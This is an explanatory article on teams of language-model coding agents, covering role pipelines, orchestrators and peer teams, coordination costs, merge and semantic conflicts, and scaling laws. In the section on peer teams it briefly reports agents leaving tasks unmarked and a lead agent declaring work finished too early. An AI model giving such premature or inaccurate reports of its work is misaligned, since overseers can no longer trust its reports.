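# Teams of language-model agents in software development: what coordination costs and how many agents can work together

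## How teams of coding agents are built and how they divide the work

A team of coding agents is a group of AI programs that work on the same piece of software at the same time. Each agent combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with ordinary software that lets the model open files, edit code and run programs. Teams range from two agents to, in a few projects, about a thousand. In many small controlled experiments, two agents do worse than one, yet some companies describe hundreds of agents building one working program. These results differ largely because some teams need more effort to coordinate than others, and that effort depends on how a team divides its work.

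### Agents, context windows and version control

On its own, a language model only writes text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a request to open a file. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before writing its next command. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished. The harness also stores files and, in a team, delivers messages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are products built this way.

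Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time. Instructions, files, command output and the agent's own earlier steps all take up room in it. For a team, the fact that each agent has its own context window matters more than the window's size. Agents can't use what another agent has read or worked out until that agent writes it down and they read it, and both the writing and the reading use tokens.

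Programmers keep a project's files and the history of every change to them in a repository, usually managed with a program called Git. An agent or person who wants to change something without disturbing anyone else starts a branch, a separate line of history that begins as a copy of the current files. A merge brings the branch back into the main line. Git compares both versions with their last common ancestor and keeps every change that only one side made. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, developers propose a merge by opening a pull request. To check that the program still works, they run its test suite, a collection of small programs that call the software's functions and compare the results with the right answers. Agents run the same suite to check their own work.

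### Why use several agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers, says several agents consistently outperform one in three situations: when the work can run in parallel, when a single context window would fill up with irrelevant material, and when parts of the job need specialised tools and instructions.

The obvious reason to use several agents is that they can work at the same time on parts of a job that do not depend on one another. Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), cites a time saving of up to 90 percent on complex queries in Anthropic's research product, which uses several agents to search the web. However, Anthropic warns in its guide that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation in total, and it names thoroughness, not speed, as the main benefit.

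Separate context windows help because a model's answers can get worse as its window fills. Anthropic's example is a customer-support agent that needs the status of one order. If it looks up the order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of order history stay in its window while it tries to diagnose a technical fault. If a second agent does the lookup, the first receives a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The saving is larger in programming, where an agent may have to read dozens of files to find the two that matter.

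Agents specialise through their instructions and tools. Anthropic observes that an agent with more than about 20 tools often picks the wrong one, and that a reviewer needs instructions to be critical, which would suit a support agent badly. The "tester" and the "programmer" in an agent team are often the same model with different instructions, so they don't differ in knowledge as a human tester and programmer would.

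The best-known success of a team of agents is Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which searches the web. Epoch AI reports that it beat a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Coding agents change the repository that the other agents are reading, whereas web search leaves its sources unchanged. For this reason, Epoch AI singles out Claude Code as the exception among the systems it reviewed.

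Suppose a web shop wants discount codes, so that a customer who types SPRING10 at the checkout gets 10 percent off. The shop's program then needs a database table that stores the codes, a function that computes the reduced total, an input field on the checkout page, and tests. One agent could do all this in a single session, and for a job this small it probably should. But the example can illustrate the four common ways of dividing the work, which teams also use on large programs.

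### A pipeline of job roles

The oldest arrangement is modeled on a software company. Each agent gets a job title and passes its work to the next agent. Two research systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev, made this design well known, and both were presented at major conferences in 2024.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among five roles. Given the request for discount codes, the Product Manager agent would write a requirements document specifying that a customer can enter one code per order and that an expired code brings up an error message. The Architect agent turns this into a list of files, data structures and function definitions. The Project Manager agent makes a task list from the design, the Engineer agent writes the files, and the QA Engineer agent writes tests for them. The agents communicate through these documents, which have a fixed format for each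 role. Hong and colleagues avoided free conversation because it distorts information after a few retellings. The documents go into a shared pool, each role subscribes to the kinds it needs, and an agent starts only once everything it depends on has arrived. The Engineer agent also runs its own code and gets up to three attempts to repair it.

ChatDev relies on conversation, which MetaGPT avoids, but only between two agents at a time. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) splits development into design, coding and testing, and divides these into five subtasks. For each subtask, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. For example, a reviewer agent might point out that the discount function doesn't handle expired codes, and the programmer agent then rewrites it. The exchange ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. To reduce invented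 or incomplete code, Qian and colleagues let the agent carrying out the instructions ask for details before answering, such as the exact name of a software library. Only the solution goes on to the next phase, so the tester agent receives the discount function without the discussion that produced it. This keeps the tester's context short, but the tester doesn't learn why the function was written that way.

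Both systems ran their steps one after another, so they could not gain from parallel work. They also had no merge conflicts, because no two agents edited the code at the same time.

The programs were tiny compared with working software. MetaGPT's own benchmark held 70 tasks, including mini-games, image processing and data visualisation, and Hong and colleagues used seven of them for their comparisons. The resulting programs averaged 251 lines of code in about five files. ChatDev was tested on 1,200 short program descriptions and produced an average of 144 lines in four or five files. Qian and colleagues called the technology more suitable for prototypes than for complex real-world applications.

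Within that range the roles appeared to help. In a test on two tasks, Hong and colleagues scored a lone Engineer agent 1 out of 4 for whether its program ran and a team of four roles 4 out of 4, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. In ChatDev, 88 percent of programs ran, against 36 percent for GPT-Engineer, a single agent that used about a third of the tokens. But GPT-Engineer wrote each program in one step, while ChatDev's agents reviewed, ran and repaired theirs, so the comparison mixes the effect of having several agents with the effect of having several attempts. Qian and colleagues provide better evidence from a variant of ChatDev that kept the whole procedure but removed the role descriptions. The share of programs that ran fell to 58 percent. That test used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, and the result is evidence for detailed instructions at least as much as for a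 team. Hong's and Qian's papers also each report that their own system beats the other by a wide margin, which is a reason not to rely on either ranking.

Later work varied the order of the roles. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025) used MetaGPT to build three pipelines, each modeled on a traditional way of running a software project. They tried each pipeline on 11 small projects with four models, for a total of 132 runs. Waterfall, a strict sequence of phases, was the most efficient. Agile, an iterative process, produced the best code but needed more computation. They compared the pipelines only with one another, so it is unknown whether any of them would have beaten a single agent.

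The design is weakest at the handoff between roles. Each MetaGPT role works from the previous role's document and not from the project itself. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that, as a result, files end up where the Architect agent planned them instead of where the task expects them. In the web shop, an Architect agent that has never opened the existing pricing code could easily plan new code that duplicates it. Anthropic describes an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer in which the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. It gives no figures, but it also faults the handoff, because the tester works without the implementer's reasons for its choices.

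Neither system is in wide use in its original form. In January 2026 OpenBMB, the group behind ChatDev, replaced it with a platform where users assemble agent workflows for any purpose without writing code. *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes this as a move away from the "virtual software company", and the project's front page now labels the old version ["Legacy"](#). MetaGPT became a commercial product.

 

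According to Cheng's *From MetaGPT to Atoms*, DeepWisdom launched Atoms as MGX in February 2025 and renamed it in January 2026. Atoms still gives its agents roles such as researcher, product manager and engineer, and its customers include people who cannot program.

Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that fixed roles would fade and that models would learn in training when to start helpers and how to share work with them. Claude Code has moved partly in that direction. It has no fixed set of agents, and the model decides whether to start others, how many, and what each should do.

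### An orchestrator with workers

In this arrangement one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands the parts to worker agents and collects the results. The workers can work without information about each other. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, used a larger version with planners and workers to build a web browser.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the main agent in Claude Code starts a worker, called a subagent, by writing it a message that describes the task. The subagent's context window begins with this message, its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file and, in most cases, a snapshot of the repository's state. It does not receive the main agent's conversation with the user or the files the main agent has already read. The subagent works alone and returns a final report to the main agent, while its searches and failed attempts stay in its own context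 window.

By default, up to 20 subagents can run at once, and subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. Each subagent starts fresh and returns a single report, with two exceptions: a subagent called a "fork" begins with a copy of the whole conversation, and subagents that the main agent has named can message each other.

For the discount codes, the orchestrator would first read the shop's code and decide on a function signature, such as `apply_discount(total, percent)`. It would then start one worker for the database table, one for the function and one for the checkout page. If the orchestrator doesn't tell the checkout worker whether to write 10 percent as `10` or `0.10`, that worker has no other agent to ask. It can read the function, if the other worker has finished it and it can access the file, or it can guess. At the end, the orchestrator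 receives the three workers' reports, combines their changes, runs the test suite and fixes any failures.

The strength of this design is that one agent has an overview of the whole job. That agent is also the bottleneck, because every decision that concerns two workers has to go through its context window, which Anthropic warns can fill up with many detailed reports. For jobs too big to coordinate one turn at a time, such as a change to 500 files, Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends a "dynamic workflow", in which a script starts the subagents and holds the plan instead of the orchestrator.

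### A peer team with a shared task list

In a peer team, agents of equal standing decide among themselves who does what. Claude Code's agent teams come close to this, although they keep a leader. The feature is experimental, and users have to turn it on.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* lists four components of an agent team. The lead is the session the user started. The teammates are additional full sessions, each with its own context window. The task list records each task as pending, in progress or completed, and the mailbox carries messages between agents.

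The lead first writes tasks to the list. A task can depend on others, and the harness blocks agents from claiming it until those are complete. A teammate that has finished a task claims the next free one. The harness locks the task file during each claim so that two agents cannot claim the same task at once. A team of Claude agents that wrote a compiler also used task locks. Each message goes to one named recipient, so to inform everyone, an agent has to send a separate message to each colleague. When a teammate stops, the harness notifies the lead and includes the teammate's final answer.

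In the discount-code example, one teammate would claim the database table and another the pricing function, while the checkout field would stay on the task list until the function was complete. If the second teammate decides that the function should take a fraction instead of a percentage, it can write directly to whichever teammate builds the checkout page, which subagents in their basic form cannot do. This helps only if the sender notices that its decision affects another teammate's work.

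Anthropic acknowledges that teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it. It also says that the lead sometimes does the work itself instead of waiting for teammates, or declares the team finished too early.

All teammates also work in the same folder. Claude Code can give a subagent a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository on its own branch, but does not do so for agent teams. Two teammates that edit the same file may overwrite each other's changes, and Git will not report a conflict because no merge takes place. Anthropic advises giving each teammate its own set of files.

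### A split along the code's own modules

Orchestrators and task lists determine which agents communicate with each other, but not how to split the work, which Anthropic calls the most important design decision. It advises dividing the work by context, so that material that belongs together in one agent's context window stays with one agent. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows how the feature works.

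Work on a well-organised program can be divided by module. A module is a part of a program that the other parts use only through a small set of functions, called its interface. In the web shop, pricing and checkout might be two modules with separate files. Before the work starts, the user or an orchestrator fixes the interface between them. Here it is the function `apply_discount(total, percent)`, which takes an amount in euros and a whole number from 0 to 100 and returns the reduced amount. One agent then writes the table, the function and the tests for both. Another builds the checkout field and tests it with a stand-in until the real function is ready. The two agents need to share only the description of the interface, whereas the role pipeline would have needed a handoff at every stage.

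*Contract-Coding* (2026) builds a whole system around such a description, which it calls a "contract". Agents work from the contract in parallel, and the system collects their changes to it only after every agent in the current round has finished. If one agent adds a width to an interface and another adds a colour, the system keeps both additions, because keeping only the latest change would silently discard the other. This does not help when the two additions contradict each other or express the same thing under two names, a problem *Contract-Coding* leaves to future work.

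A split by module works with any way of passing messages. Claude Code's `/batch` command, for example, has an orchestrator divide one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request. But the program has to separate cleanly into modules. If the shop computes prices in a dozen scattered places, any split will divide the discount feature between agents. Someone also has to get the interface right before the code behind it exists.

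### Coordination overhead

Coordination overhead is the extra tokens, time and errors that result from dividing work among agents instead of giving it all to one. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It attributes the increase to duplicated context, messages between agents and summarising results, but doesn't say how much each contributes. The range is a vendor's rule of thumb, and some of the extra tokens may have gone into more thorough work.

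Messages are the most visible part of coordination. The sender uses tokens to write each message, every recipient uses tokens to read it, and it then takes up space in each recipient's context window for the rest of the task.

Re-reading shared material can easily cost more. If each agent needs to read 20,000 tokens of the shop's code and instructions before it can do anything useful, four agents need to read 80,000. Forks reduce this cost because a provider can reuse the processing already done on the shared beginning of the conversation.

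Waiting adds time but uses few tokens. In a role pipeline, one agent works while the others wait. In a peer team, one unfinished task can delay every task that depends on it.

Two agents duplicate work when they solve the same problem without knowing it. The checkout agent and the pricing agent, for example, may each write a function that formats amounts in euros. The shop pays for both functions, and somebody has to maintain them.

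The last part is integration errors, which appear only when the agents' contributions are combined, and the tokens and time used to find and fix them. This part is hard to measure because a team that leaves these errors in place uses fewer tokens but produces a worse program, so a token count alone would make the team look efficient. Reducing one part can also increase another. Agents that send fewer messages save tokens at first, but may later duplicate work or produce changes that fail to merge.

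### Merge conflicts and semantic conflicts

Integration errors come in a form that Git detects and a form that it does not. Suppose the shop already has this function in its main line:

```python
# pricing.py
def apply_discount(total, percent):
    return total - total * percent / 100
```

Suppose one agent changes the last line so that it rounds to whole cents, and another agent changes the same line on its own branch so that the total cannot fall below zero. Git cannot merge the two versions automatically, so it stops and marks the line. This is called a merge conflict, and someone has to combine the two edits by hand.

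Now suppose the agents edit different files:

```python
# Branch A, pricing.py: the discount is now a fraction, 0.10 for 10 percent
def apply_discount(total, rate):
    return total * (1 - rate)

# Branch B, checkout.py: a new call, written for the old version
new_total = apply_discount(50, 10)
```

The agent on branch A has also corrected every existing call to the function, so its tests pass. The tests on branch B pass too, because that branch still contains the old function. Git merges the two branches without reporting a conflict, since no line changed on both sides. In the merged program, an order of 50 euros comes to 50 × (1 − 10), or minus 450 euros. This is a semantic conflict, in which the edits fit together as text but rely on contradictory assumptions. Rerunning the test suite after the merge would reveal it only if some test checks the checkout amount with the real pricing function,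 since a test that uses a stand-in would still pass.

Researchers classify conflicts in slightly different ways. Classical work on merging, which *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) applies to coding agents, separates textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, use three layers. They would call it a build conflict if branch A had added a required input to the function, because a compiler can reject the old call before the program runs. They reserve "semantic" for contradictions that survive compilation. In a discussion of conflicts that Git does not detect, it is simpler to call both kinds semantic.

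Merge conflicts are the easier kind to count. Xu and colleagues took pairs of agent-written pull requests that had been open at the same time in the same repository, one pair per repository, and replayed the merge. Of the 601 pairs from the same product, such as Codex, 19.8 percent conflicted, compared with 41.7 percent of the 115 pairs from different products. In 15.1 percent of the conflict reports, both sides had created the same file with different contents, a clear case of duplicated work. *AgenticFlict* (2026) checked each agent-written pull request against its target branch and found textual conflicts in 27.67 percent of more than 107,000.

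These numbers show how often uncoordinated agents make conflicting changes. They are a poor guide to organised teams, since nothing suggests that most of the agents shared a task list or could communicate with each other. Neither study compares the rates with those of human programmers in the same repositories. Both studies count only textual conflicts, and semantic conflicts would add to the totals.

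*CodeCRDT* (2025) describes agents that write into a shared document whose data structure combines all simultaneous edits automatically, so merges never fail. The agents still declared the same thing twice, passed values of the wrong type and referred to code that no longer existed. An inspection of 60 of the 600 runs gave an overall rate of 5 to 10 percent for such errors, but also rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These figures cannot all describe the same quantity, so it is unclear how often the errors occurred.

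## Theory: why coordination should cost more as a team grows

The best-known account of how coordination grows with team size is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. The book is about human programmers, but researchers who study teams of agents often start from it.

### Brooks's argument

Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only in jobs such as picking cotton, where the workers don't need to talk to each other. Managers who measure work in man-months, the amount one person does in a month, assume that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve.

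Software is different, partly because some of the work has to happen in order. Extra workers can't speed up a step that depends on the result of the previous one, and Brooks thought debugging was often like this. Newcomers also have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan before they are useful. Each worker has to be trained, so the total effort spent on training rises in proportion to the number of workers.

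Communication can grow much faster than the team. If every agent has to coordinate with every other, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each agent has n − 1 colleagues and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Four agents form 6 pairs, 16 form 120, and 1,000 form 499,500. If the team communicates only through one coordinator, there are n − 1 links, which gives 3, 15 and 999 for the same team sizes.

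Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", combines these costs. His example is a job of 12 man-months, planned to take three people four months. They take two months to do the first month's work, which leaves nine man-months, so they would finish at the end of month five, a month late. If their manager then adds two people, one of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two complete two man-months of work. The five then have seven man-months of work left, which would take them until shortly before the middle of month five, sooner than the three would have finished alone. Brooks's conclusion that the project ends just as late therefore depends on further losses from dividing the job again and testing it for longer, for which he gives no figures. He admitted that the law was an outrageous oversimplification.

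Brooks also wrote that the largest number of people who can usefully work on a project depends on how many independent subtasks it has. This limit does not depend on communication.

### Amdahl's law with a communication term

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how far extra processors can speed up a job when part of it has to run in sequence. If p is the share of the job that processors, or agents, can do in parallel and n is their number, then

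speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

The denominator is the team's completion time as a fraction of the time one agent would need. The sequential part takes 1 − p regardless of team size, and the parallel part shrinks to p/n. If a tenth of the job is sequential, no team can be more than ten times as fast as one agent.

Amdahl's law leaves out communication, so its curve flattens but never falls. Suppose now that each pair of agents costs the team 0.0005 of the time that one agent would need for the whole job. For a job of 100 hours, that is three minutes per pair. With a tenth of the work sequential,

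time = 0.1 + 0.9/n + 0.0005 · n(n − 1)/2

Twelve agents need 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.033 = 0.208 of the original time, a speedup of about 4.8, which is the highest for any team size. With 32 agents, the parallel work takes only 0.028, but communication among the 496 pairs takes 0.248, and the speedup drops to about 2.7. Sixty agents take exactly as long as one. If all communication goes through one coordinator and each link takes the same time as before, communication takes 0.0005 · (n − 1) for n agents. The best team size is then near 42, with a speedup of about 7.

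| Agents | Pairs | Speedup without communication | Speedup if all pairs communicate | Speedup with one coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 66 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 120 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 496 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| 42 | 861 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9.9 | 0.004 | 1.7 |

The constants are illustrative, and other values would change the best team size. Cutting the communication overhead per pair to a tenth raises the best size only from 12 to 26 when all pairs communicate, but from about 42 to about 134 with a coordinator.

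The formula for pairs is also pessimistic, because it assumes that conversations happen one after another while everyone else waits. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) lets them overlap. Its Universal Scalability Law, which engineers use to predict the performance of computer systems, extends Amdahl's law with a term for pairwise communication time, which is divided among the workers. The time spent communicating then grows in proportion to n instead of n². Gunther compares this term to Brooks's law, and it too produces a best size, √((1 − σ)/κ), where σ is the sequential share and κ is the coefficient of the pairwise term. Dividing the communication time in the example this way makes κ 0.00025, so the best size is 60 agents, with a speedup of 7.7. Overlapping conversations saves time but no tokens, since the 1,770 exchanges among those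 60 agents still add up to almost nine tenths of the original job.

Both laws describe a job of fixed size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often take on more work. If the parallel part of the job grows in proportion to n, then n processors do (1 − p) + pn times as much work as one in the same time. With p = 0.9, 1,000 agents could do about 900 times as much as one, though Gunther notes that truly linear growth has been difficult to achieve in practice. Claims about very large teams therefore depend on whether the work grows with the team. A thousand agents could hardly share the small, fixed job of adding discount codes to a web shop, but they might all stay busy building a thousand unrelated features.

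The sequential part of a job may also be work done by a person. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models this part as the decisions that agents can't infer for themselves, and in that model adding agents doesn't shorten it.

### A test with one to five agents

These formulas describe processors, and whether they fit agents has to be tested. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared agent teams with distributed systems, which are groups of computers that do one job together by exchanging messages. They list four properties that agents share with these computers: each sees only local information, they communicate through messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can fail. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect, since agents communicate in ambiguous natural language and a failing agent may produce a plausible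 wrong answer instead of stopping. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, has the same reservation but considers the underlying coordination problems identical.

Mieczkowski and colleagues built teams of one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write a library of 20 Python functions for arithmetic, sales data or drawing, with each function in its own file and tests already supplied. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 functions were independent of one another. In the mixed version, ten functions formed a chain, each building on the one before, and in the most sequential version the chain had 16 functions. In each round, the harness showed every agent the current task list, all agents replied at once, and the harness executed the commands in their replies. The researchers ran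 every combination five times.

In one experiment, a script assigned all the functions before work began and gave each chain to a single agent. For five agents, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of at most 3.6 on the parallel version of the task, 1.7 on the mixed version and 1.2 on the sequential version. The measured speedups followed the same order, with almost no gain on sequential work. On parallel work, the typical speedup across team sizes was 2.19, significantly below the limit, although the shortfall was not significant for teams of Claude agents considered separately.

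In another experiment, the agents chose their own functions and exchanged messages about who would do what. Their median speedup over a single agent was 0.88, against 1.36 for pre-assigned teams, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. The agents tried to edit the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round, and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. The median run had 19 test failures along the way, compared with 4 for pre-assigned teams. In one team of three Gemini agents, all three claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, with one planning to round to two decimal places and another to three.

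Self-organising teams also sent more messages than pre-assigned teams, and the number increased with team size. They spent more rounds communicating without completing anything. Some of the messages were chatter, which pre-assigned teams produced too. In one run, 45 percent of replies were useless, many of them from an idle agent congratulating a colleague on each finished function. In another, a Claude agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row to say it was still blocked.

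Self-organisation had one advantage, which distributed-systems theory also predicts. A team with fixed assignments must wait for its slowest member, known as a straggler, while agents that choose their own work can take over unfinished tasks. In teams with fixed assignments, the slowest agent finished a median of 2.64 seconds after the average one in each round, compared with 1.42 seconds in self-organising teams. This saving was far too small to make up for the conflicts.

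On sequential work, pre-assigned teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, for a speedup of 1.13 times. In self-organising teams, token use rose with team size, but the speedup showed no clear trend.

The experiment supports Amdahl's law as an upper limit on speedup, and shows that letting agents divide the work themselves can eliminate the entire speedup. It is weaker evidence for using an orchestrator, because the script that assigned the functions knew every dependency in advance, whereas an orchestrator agent has to discover them and may get them wrong. Many of the functions were also only a few lines long, so a message about one could easily be longer than the function itself. On tasks that take hours, the same message would be a much smaller share of the work.

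Other features of the method favour the self-organising teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the limit on rounds and excluded those that kept failing. All 91 repeats were in self-organising teams, so the median of 0.88 leaves out some of the worst cases. The harness also counted a function as complete when an agent said it was, without checking that it passed its tests. The teams had at most five agents, too few to show the best team size that a pairwise coordination cost predicts.

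### The argument from impossible consensus

More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes, but *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post by a researcher in software verification, argues that mathematical limits on coordination hold for agents of any intelligence. The post disputes some people's conclusion that coordination will stop being a problem within a few model generations.

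A prompt in ordinary language fits many programs, and each agent in a team writes one component. The components work together only if at least one program satisfies the prompt and agrees with all of them. In the web shop, the prompt allows discounts to be expressed as whole percentages or as fractions, but the pricing and checkout agents have to pick the same one. The post concludes that building software with several agents is a consensus problem, in which separate parties have to settle on one value.

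It then applies a theorem about such problems from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985). The theorem concerns programs that have to agree on 0 or 1 by exchanging messages. No procedure can guarantee that they reach a decision if even one of them may stop without warning. The theorem assumes that the programs are deterministic, meaning that the same state and the same message always lead to the same next step. It also assumes that every message eventually arrives, but with no upper limit on the delay. The programs have no shared clock and can't use time-outs, so they can't tell whether another program has stopped or is just slow.

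The proof shows how a group of programs can remain undecided forever. A situation is open if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. Some starting situation must be open. If none were, two starting situations that differ in only one program's input would lead to opposite decisions. If that program stopped at once, the others could not tell the two situations apart, yet they would have to decide differently. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open situation, some order of delivering the messages leads to another open one. Repeating this step produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no program decides.

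According to *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a team of agents can't guarantee both that its program is correct and that it will ever agree on one. This is because an agent reads a message only after finishing its current step, which may take arbitrarily long, and it may hang or accidentally shut itself down. In the post's example, two agents keep reversing each other's design decision.

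This is right as a statement about guarantees, under the theorem's assumptions. It implies much less about how well teams perform, because a run that never reaches a decision requires an unlucky order of events at every step. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not show that such problems are unsolvable in practice. They suggested requiring only that a decision be reached with probability 1, which a procedure that makes random choices can achieve. The post defends the assumptions about delays and crashes but not the one about determinism, even though language models usually choose their words partly at random.

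The assumptions about time are also easy to drop. A harness can set a time limit and restart an agent that exceeds it, and Claude Code already notifies the lead agent when a teammate stops. The post cites later proofs that consensus becomes possible if message delays have a limit or if the parties can detect crashes, even unreliably. It suggests giving agents a tool to check whether other agents are still running, though a running agent may still be stuck.

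A central repository makes a larger difference. Agents that share one don't need to exchange messages to reach a decision, because the main branch accepts merges one at a time. Once one version of `apply_discount` is merged, all the other agents have to fit their work to it. As the post notes, they may have to discard work based on a different choice, but they can still reach agreement. How much they discard depends on how often they make incompatible choices and how soon they find out, and more capable agents could improve both.

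The theorem also assumes that the programs are given the question they have to settle. In the web shop, the two agents never discuss the format of the discount because neither identifies it as something to decide. The theorem does not cover this failure, which produces semantic conflicts. A more capable orchestrator could help here by specifying the format in advance.

The post's other theorem covers groups in which some members may do anything, including telling different colleagues different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that the reliable members of such a group can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of it. The post treats an agent that misreads the prompt as an unreliable member, and infers that a team cannot reach consensus if a third or more of its agents misread it. The analogy is loose. The 1982 paper shows that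 the two-thirds limit disappears if members can sign their messages, and the post itself says voting is unlikely to work well for something as varied as software. It also notes that tests turn a misreading into a visible failure. A single failing test is enough to reject a component, however many agents misread the prompt, as long as the test is right.

### How agents differ from Brooks's programmers

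Brooks's late project suffered because new people were slow to become useful and took up an experienced colleague's time. A harness can start a copy of an agent in seconds, and the copy can read the repository without interrupting anyone. In *Self-Defining Systems*, a University of Washington white paper, Anderson, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) write that the output of human engineers grows more slowly than their number, while a workforce of agents can in theory expand almost instantly with the available computing power. Fast recruitment removes the time spent on training, but it doesn't reduce the number of pairs of agents that may need to coordinate or the share of the work that has to happen in order. Anderson and colleagues mainly have in mind thousands of agents that try out alternative designs in parallel, which requires less coordination than writing one program together. They list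 consistent decision-making across a changing population of agents as an open research problem.

Agents also lack lasting memory. A programmer who has spent a month learning a system remembers it for years, but a new agent session starts with only what is in its instructions and files. In *The Mythical Agent Month*, McKinney, a software developer who runs many agents in parallel, describes them as a team with "no persistent memory and no shared understanding" of what they are building. Notes in the repository help, but each new session has to use tokens to read them. Agents therefore need little of the training Brooks describes at any one time, but they need it again every session, and they need more as the code grows. McKinney reports that agents in two of his projects began to struggle at around 100,000 lines.

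Using copies of the same model may not reduce the need for communication, even though copies tend to make the same choices. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, all three Gemini agents claimed the same function when they should have chosen different ones, and two of them differed on the number of decimal places, which should have been the same.

The most useful difference from human teams may be that the designer of a harness decides which agents can communicate with each other. Human colleagues talk whether or not their manager planned it, but a basic Claude Code subagent can report only to the agent that started it. Agents without a shared channel still need to agree, however. According to McKinney, separate sessions produce contradictory plans, and a person has to reconcile them.

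### Possible channels and actual messages

The formula n(n − 1)/2 counts the pairs that could communicate. It does not predict how many of them will, how long their messages will be or how much work the messages will save. In a program with well-separated modules, most of the 499,500 pairs in a team of 1,000 may never have anything to discuss. Dividing the work along its dependencies is meant to keep most pairs from needing to communicate.

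Suppose each agent in the worked example has to coordinate with only four others, however large the team becomes, and these conversations can overlap. Communication then adds 4 × 0.0005 = 0.002 of the job to each agent's work at any team size. Although each conversation takes as much work as before, the speedup no longer peaks at 12 agents. It keeps rising towards 9.8, just below the limit of 10 that Amdahl's law sets without any communication. Researchers can find out which of these cases a real team resembles only by measuring how its communication grows with team size, as *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) does for token use.

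## Run logs: tokens and messages at different team sizes

The harness that runs a team can log every message, file operation and model call, along with the number of tokens the model read and wrote. Researchers can use these logs to count the tokens a team uses instead of assuming an overhead for each pair of agents, as the worked example for Amdahl's law did. But the logs don't show which tokens are coordination overhead. If the checkout agent in the web shop reads the pricing function before calling it, those tokens are overhead only if one agent doing the whole job would not have needed them, and researchers can't tell that from the team's log.

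### Token use in a role pipeline

Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenomics*, logged runs of ChatDev, a pipeline in which pairs of agents with job roles design, write and test a program by talking to each other. The runs covered 30 small tasks, from generating Fibonacci numbers to building a chess game, and every agent used GPT-5. The researchers assigned each of ChatDev's phases to one of six stages of development and added up the tokens used in each stage.

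| Stage | Runs that included it | Average share of tokens in those runs | Share over all 30 runs | Input as a share of the stage's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| Coding | 30 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Code completion | 6 | 26.8% | about 5% | 47.7% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 59.4% | 51.4% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | about 4% | 60.8% |
| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 80.2% |

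The published averages add up to more than 100 percent because code completion and testing took place in only some of the runs. Counting a missing stage as zero gives the shares over all 30 runs.

Code review used about seven times as many tokens as writing the first version. During review, a reviewer agent and a programmer agent pass the complete code back and forth, so in the web shop a comment on one line of the discount function would mean reading the whole program again. Salim and colleagues suggest that a person could look at the code before the review starts, to prevent loops that use many tokens.

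A single agent would also use some of these tokens, since it too tests and corrects its code. Salim and colleagues ran no single-agent baseline, so they could not separate coordination overhead from ordinary checking within the 59.4 percent.

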